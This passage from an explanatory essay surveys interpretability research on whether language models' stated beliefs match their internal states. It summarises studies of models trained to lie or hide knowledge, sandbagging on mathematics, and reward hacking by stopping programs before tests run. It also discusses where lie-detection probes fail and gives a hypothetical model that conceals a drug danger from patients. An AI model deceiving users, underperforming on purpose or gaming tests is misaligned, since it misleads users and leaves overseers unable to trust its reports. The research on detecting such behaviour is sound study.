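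Some of the lost payoff may also be unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so in about half of these games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chose A there would be failing to use the payoffs in its prompt rather than its estimate of the opponent. The models also favored certain letters. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B, even if B was listed first.

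Steering gave more direct evidence that the decoded beliefs had some influence on play. Sobotka and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward a different estimate of the opponent. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, the model's play moved closer to how it played against an opponent who fit that estimate. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, however, the result was close to chance. Putting the decoded beliefs in the prompt changed the models' play considerably but didn't consistently improve it.

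The models in these experiments had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. In just 8.5% of trials of the two-action game, the newer GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its own stated beliefs. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. These results, along with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, suggest that the gap between stated beliefs and actions shrinks as models improve but can return when the task gets harder.

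### Following a computation to the answer

If we could follow information from the prompt to the answer, we wouldn't have to infer from payoffs whether the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influence one another and the output. They tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

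One circuit affects whether the model answers a question or declines. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it couldn't find a record of him. According to the graph, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

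The circuit can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. These features could be a belief that the model knows the answer, which was false here, or they may only represent that the name is familiar, which would have been correct. The intervention is good evidence that the features influence the answer, but it doesn't show what they represent.

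The circuit is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

The other circuit adds numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to determine that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model replies that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method taught in school. Its explanation would be a poor guide to the computation, even though its answer is right and it has no apparent reason to lie.

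The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also affects citations. It is active when the model predicts the year for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A state that affects sums and citations in the same way is a better candidate for information the model uses than one that affects a single test question.

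Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical example, closer to the drug case, in which an internal judgment about the patient did guide the model's advice. They described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

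These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model is imperfect, and the graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another or why a feature stays inactive. So tracing can provide good evidence that a state influences an answer, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a graph contained no path from the "false" state to the breakfast schedule, the method might have missed one.

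### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. For the drug model, the distinction would work like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
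|---|---|---|
| Observation: the probe's readings go with the model's warnings | Researchers can predict warnings from the activations | Whether the state contributes to the warnings |
| Intervention: changing the state changes the advice, on average, across a set of prompts | The change affects advice under the tested conditions | Whether the model normally produces its advice this way |
| Counterfactual: in this conversation, a different state would have led to a different schedule | The state made a difference to this schedule | Whether it would make a difference in other conversations |

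Observing a state alongside a behavior doesn't show that the state influences the behavior, because something else may cause both. For example, an earlier layer might recognize the name of a blood thinner, and this might separately trigger the probe and the warning. Changing the state while leaving the earlier layer alone would test this.

Pushing the state toward "false" may be enough to produce a warning even if the model usually produces warnings another way. Removing the state may have no effect, even if the model normally uses it, because a second mechanism can produce the same warning. So researchers need to test both adding and removing a state, and even then they can't conclude that they have found the only mechanism.

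Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are exceptionally difficult to establish. Researchers can rerun the same conversation with one state changed, which nobody can do with a patient, but they have to decide what else should be allowed to change. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that got Claude to start giving dangerous instructions before it stopped itself. They suppressed features that mark the start of a new sentence. When they kept the model's attention patterns fixed, it mostly refused outright, but when they let attention respond to the change, it went on giving instructions. What the model would have done without those features therefore depends on what researchers hold fixed.

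Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They judged this from the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so the study doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong. But the wording matters here because "the model encodes that the drugs are dangerous" can sound like a claim about what the model believes.

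### What a gap could mean

If researchers find accurate information in a model's activations but the model acts as if the information weren't there, the model may have a belief that only weakly controls its actions. A smoker may believe that cigarettes will kill him and still smoke. We have good reason to say he believes it if he also buys life insurance and tells his children never to start. In the same way, the agent that walked into a wall may believe the wall is there if the same information usually affects its routes and answers.

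Theories of belief differ on how weakly a state can control behavior and still count as a belief. An interpretationist who accepts Stalnaker's definition of belief as a disposition to act can allow for lapses, but not for a belief that a model almost never acts on when it matters. A representationalist can accept weaker control, because a state might still contribute to reasoning even if a habit, such as a preference for the letter A, usually determines the final choice.

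The model may have stored the information without using it. Sobotka and colleagues don't think this is a serious objection to their conclusion. They follow game theory in treating a belief as an estimate of a hidden fact, and they don't assume that the model uses the estimate they decode. If it acts on some other representation, it has still failed to use accurate information available to it. This is a good answer to the question of why the model plays badly, but it doesn't establish what the model believes, because the other representation might contain a different estimate of the opponent that explains its moves better.

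Researchers could test whether a state has weak control over the model's behavior or is merely stored by changing it and looking for effects well beyond the original task. In the drug case, they could check the model's warnings to pharmacists, its answers about side effects and its choice of doses. If several of these change in the right way but the schedule doesn't, the state looks more like a belief with limited control. If nothing changes, and the same kind of edit works on a state that researchers already know the model uses, the model may be storing the information without using it.

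Finally, there may be no gap at all, because researchers have measured the model's beliefs or preferences wrongly. Suppose the probe is right that the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the two drugs are dangerous together. If the model values a safe recommendation at 1 and a dangerous one at −10, recommending the drugs has an expected value of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9.

Recommending nothing has a value of 0, so the belief-action gap is 8.9. But if the model wants to harm the user and its values are reversed, recommending the drugs is worth 8.9 and the gap is zero. The same reading and schedule could come from a well-meaning model that fails to act on its belief or from a malicious one that acts on it perfectly.

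## When a model's words and its internal readings disagree

The drug model is made up, so nobody can check what it really believes. But researchers have produced similar conflicts in real models by giving them a character to play, training them on false facts or training them to lie. They know how each conflict arose, which makes it easier to judge what the model believes.

### Playing someone from the past

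A language model will tell you that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if you ask it to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a role changes anything besides the model's words. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of some period. For each character, they compiled 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

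The researchers put the model into character in four ways. They gave it either a prompt describing the character or a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. They also trained copies of the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In the most thorough method, they wrote a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

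They then applied truth probes, scaled so that 0 is the average reading for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In a separate test, they had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in probe reading | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
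|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Constitution | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned model had no period beliefs to defend. Its probe figure is for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, and its percentages are for a wider range of false claims.)

The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. It stood by 65% of the character's true beliefs, so pressure alone doesn't explain the retractions. It often retracted a claim while still talking like the character. The prompt and the biographical list also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings.

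Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason to worry. Training on the 300 answers raised the average reading for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so most of that reading has nothing to do with the role. It may instead reflect that the aether sounds like real physics. But the direction that separates what a character would accept from what it would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say.

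On the behavioral view, the model trained on 300 answers doesn't believe in the aether, because someone who believed in it wouldn't drop it so easily. The probe readings support the same conclusion. The model trained on a constitution is harder to judge, since it stood by its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe readings rose less than half as much. Someone who holds the behavioral view would say it has largely taken on its character's beliefs. A representationalist would first want to know whether the state the probe reads helps produce the model's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test this with an intervention.

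For someone who treats internal findings as further evidence, the readings are useful but weak. In the models trained on 300 answers, the chance that the model stood by a statement rose from about 7% when the probe's reading was one standard deviation below average to 27% when it was one standard deviation above. But standing by a claim is an imperfect measure of belief too. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of its false claims and only 35% of ordinary truths. The model seems unlikely to have believed the false claims more firmly, and may just have been more willing to argue about them.

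### Whether the model and the character are two believers

Perhaps the words and the readings don't conflict, because Darwin believes in the aether and the model playing him doesn't. An interpretationist would accept two believers only if doing so helped predict what happens. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) test this idea on a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. Only Roberta's mind explains what happens when someone breaks character, so Keeling and Street count two minds in the game instead of four.

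They think chatbots are different, and that it is plausible to attribute a mind to the character but not to the language model producing it. Their reasons are that a company may use several copies of a model, or different models, in a single conversation, and that models behave much less like agents outside conversations with a user. On this view, the character's beliefs belong to a pattern in the conversation, which can continue even if a different copy of the model writes the next reply.

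This argument works better for the usual assistant character than for Darwin. When a model gives up the claim that the aether exists but goes on talking like Darwin, the best explanation seems to be that something with modern beliefs is playing him, as Roberta plays the queen. It might be the assistant character that is playing him, not the underlying network. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) discusses a suggestion by Chalmers that a model that never dropped a character would really have that character's mental states, at least in the interpretationist's sense, because calling it role-play would no longer help us predict anything. Llama trained on a constitution comes closer to never dropping its character than Llama with a prompt, though it still abandoned more than a third of its claims.

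In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to a model or its hardware. The same network could then support a simulated Darwin who believes in the aether in one conversation and an assistant who doesn't in another. But this would make probes harder to interpret because, as Berger and Dung point out, it isn't obvious how to tell whether a pattern of activations is the model's own belief or a representation of the character's.

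von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate the two. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They then had three models play characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth. They scored each probe by how often it ranked an answer that matched the default belief above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

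Most of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tried on Llama scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could score this well just by detecting which prompt the model had received. When they put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the flat-earther's answers as more honest than the correct ones.

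Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples in which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, and the probe scored 0.98 in the same test. So when Llama plays a flat-earther, its activations still contain information that distinguishes what it would normally say from what the character says. The model's later actions show which of the two guides it. If it denied that the Earth is round but booked flights along curved routes, it would still be acting on its default belief.

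### Training a model on false facts

Training can add a false belief even when the model has no obvious reason, such as a role, to say false things. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the experiment that led a model to recommend baking cakes at 450°F, along with similar experiments on other false claims. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

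Some of the facts Llama learned were easy to believe, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, an event dated after Llama's original training data ended. Others contradicted more and more of what Llama had learned in its original training: that a well-known golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

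Slocum and colleagues asked the model about these facts directly and also had it write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told the model it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue with it over four turns. They also trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false answers. An implanted fact passed the probe test only if the probe classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false.

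For the more plausible facts, the three kinds of evidence mostly agreed. The model repeated the facts, reasoned from them, defended them under pressure and represented them much as it represented ordinary truths. On all three views, the model would count as believing them.

The models that got the same false facts from a prompt used them in their work, and the standard probes usually classified the facts as true, but the models often gave them up when challenged. If the researchers had stopped after the probes and the first few tasks, they would have had both behavioral and internal evidence for a belief that didn't last.

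After training, Llama used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probes were also less likely to classify such blatant falsehoods as true. On the behavioral view, this is an in-between case of belief, like Schwitzgebel's example of a mother who sort of believes that her son doesn't smoke marijuana. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would more likely say that Llama has stored two contradictory beliefs. Either way, a single reading for "gravity follows an inverse cube law" wouldn't show that Llama uses the law in some contexts and rejects it in others.

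In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to find the false ones. It found most of them but missed all those about events after the model's original training data. They write that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". The probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe may therefore detect where the model learned a fact even when the model believes it.

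Later experiments have made these results look less secure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes early attempts in which a model reliably stated an implanted belief when asked but often didn't use it in other tasks. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small Qwen model to believe any fact that appeared in a special part of its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the share of such responses rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

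Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. Yet under questioning, the trained model abandoned its false facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact, so the internal reading made the belief look firmer than it was.

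Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt. Its belief rate rose on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Training a model on a measure of belief makes a good score on that measure weaker evidence of belief.

### When an implanted belief doesn't do its job

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a belief that passed the behavioral tests but then failed in a way nobody would have noticed by talking to the model. Language models sometimes learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program stop before its tests can run. Models that learn this can become more willing to deceive or harm people in other settings. Telling the model in training prompts that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this, perhaps because the model then doesn't come to see itself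 as a rule-breaker.

Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by giving Llama 3.3 70B the belief in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents describing cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, applied this attitude to related questions and kept it in debates. It also rated its own cheating more favorably. By Slocum and colleagues' behavioral standards, it believed the documents.

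The belief did not reduce misalignment. After learning to cheat, models with the extra documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without them. For models without the documents, adding the right prompt during training kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In another experiment, models given documents linking cheating with particular ethical views did express those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny think that the documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one, such as the one between cheating and being bad.

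The three views can explain this differently. On the behavioral view, a model's beliefs depend on how it would respond to prompts, and further training changes the model itself. This view can therefore hold that the model did believe cheating was acceptable until the training changed it. Lewis's interpreter can also consider what would have happened to the system in other circumstances, so the model's response to training would be evidence about what it believed beforehand. A representationalist might say that the documents gave the model a new belief and left an older one in place.

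### Saying something without vouching for it

To lie, a model has to assert something it believes to be false. A model playing Darwin might say false things without asserting them, as an actor does. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true of someone but would be absurd to assert, because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it.

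Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 language models whether sentences like this make sense when someone called Robin says them. Most models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and by 40 if they didn't.

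So the models can distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. But they don't seem to work this out from what Robin must believe. When Zheng and colleagues asked which situations Robin might be in, the models often chose ones in which, according to their own earlier answers, Robin wouldn't say the sentence. The models' written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it.

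If a user asks for a scene in which a fictional doctor calls two drugs safe, the assistant model can write the line without asserting it. A direct answer to a patient looks like a real assertion, but we still can't conclude that the model believes it, because a speaker can know that assertions should express beliefs and still lie. Zheng and colleagues also tested only how the models judged Robin's sentences, not whether the models believed their own.

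### Detecting lies

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models had learned to tell in training. One of their detectors was a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed in 2025, which is trained on the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed to be honest and when it is instructed to deceive. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, for which guessing would score 0.5.

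| Detector | Lies from prompts | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the chains of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were evident in the reasoning. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe also did badly on a model that was prompted, rather than trained, to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so the training wasn't the only reason it failed. The probe may have learned to recognize explicit instructions to deceive, which are absent from most of the cases safety researchers worry about.

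Newer probes are better at detecting some lies. Several Chinese models give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports honesty scores below 30% for the three it tested. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes separated politically motivated falsehoods from honest answers almost perfectly in all but the smallest model. But the probes were much worse at detecting a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Across eight models with hidden goals, a measure based on the models' self-reports did about as well as one of the best probes, so probing offered little advantage over asking the models.

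A lie can use the same words as an honest answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studied models that said "I do not know the answer" to dangerous questions. Of Llama's replies, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. Directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest characters mostly tracked the wording of a reply. In Llama, they separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

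Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge by comparing the model's activations on 60 questions it could answer with those on 60 that nobody could. They put the same denial after every question. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. That is encouraging, but the lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction might have reflected a difference between the questions instead of what the model knew.

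The model that secretly takes its user to be female is an easier case for all three views. On the behavioral view, it has the belief because it uses feminine forms when translating into French. An interpreter who uses internal evidence should give little weight to a "no lie" reading from such an unreliable probe, by the same Bayesian reasoning as in the drug example. A representationalist can point to the model's written reasoning, where the claim that the user is female leads it to choose "allée" over "allé".

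### Four rules for resolving conflicts

When a model's words and internal readings disagree, a researcher could always trust behavior (what the model has said and done so far), always trust the internal reading, trust whichever better predicts new behavior, or say that the model has no belief on the matter.

| Case | Behavior wins | Internals win | Better predictor wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug model | Believes the drugs are safe | Believes they aren't | Depends on what it tells pharmacists and hospitals |
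| Llama trained on 300 answers as Darwin | Believes in the aether, until someone challenges it | Probably doesn't | Doesn't, if it drops the claim as easily as most others |
| Llama trained on inverse cube gravity | Believes it in physics problems but not when criticizing a text | Probably doesn't | Believes it only in some settings |
| Qwen trained to hide that its user is female | Has no view, judging by its answer when asked | Unclear, because the probes are unreliable | Believes the user is female |

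On the fourth rule, none of these models would have a belief about the matter in question.

Trusting behavior is sensible when we have seen a lot of it. For the drug model we have seen one reply and one schedule, which is too little to outweigh a good probe. Jose and Stastny's result is a stronger counterexample because they had tested their model's attitude to cheating in many ways, and that attitude still didn't affect later training as they had hoped. Someone could reply that the model really did believe cheating was acceptable. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a woman who has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but steps back because it looks dangerous. Perhaps the model had a similar reaction to cheating that its stated belief couldn't remove. But we would still need to know about that reaction to predict what the model will become, and the model's behavior before the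 later training didn't reveal it.

Always trusting the internal reading leads to stranger results. Von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words ranked the correct answers higher only 7% of the time. Trusting the probe here would mean saying that Llama believes 7 + 6 is 11 when the answer is in square brackets.

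A defender of this rule could say that we should use a better probe, such as the new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained, which got all these questions right. But we know that it is better only because Llama consistently says that seven plus six is thirteen when it has no reason to say anything else. We therefore need behavioral evidence to decide which probe to trust before we can use it to overrule behavior. Even a probe that passes these tests may not be reliable. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

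Using whichever kind of evidence better predicts new behavior avoids choosing a winner in advance. Suppose that researchers write ten new prompts on which the drug model might warn against the combination. Someone who trusts its earlier behavior gives each warning a probability of 5%, and someone who trusts the probe gives it 60%. If the model warns in seven of the ten, their average Brier penalties are

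0.7 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.05² ≈ 0.63 and 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

We should trust the probe here, and we have good reason to think that the model never believed the drugs were safe. If the model had given no warnings, the penalties would be 0.0025 and 0.36, and we should suspect the probe. This rule also explains why we shouldn't say that Llama believes in the aether after it gives 300 answers as Darwin. People who assumed that it did would expect it to defend the claim, and they would usually be wrong.

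The prompts have to be varied, though. A probe that detects whether an answer follows instructions would reliably predict that Llama will say "[11]", but it wouldn't measure what Llama takes seven plus six to be. Its predictions would start to fail once researchers removed the instruction or asked the model to buy something with the total. The pair of models with identical outputs, one of which plans to hide the danger, is a more serious counterexample. If that model believes the drugs are dangerous, prediction can't be all that matters. Since no laboratory has a complete record of a model's behavior, this is mainly a problem for the rule as an account of what belief is.

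When a model's words and internal readings conflict, we can sometimes conclude that it has no belief on the matter. That seems roughly right for Llama and the inverse cube law, if the question is what Llama believes in general. But applying this rule to every conflict would rule out lying, because a liar's words conflict with what the liar believes. The Qwen model that hides its view of the user's gender is a clear example. If we decided that it had no belief about the user's gender, we couldn't say that it had deceived anyone.

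We should be more willing to conclude that a model has no settled belief when both its behavior and the probe's readings vary for no apparent reason. By contrast, if the drug model warned every pharmacist and reassured every patient, it would be much more plausible that it believed the drugs were dangerous and had some reason not to tell patients.
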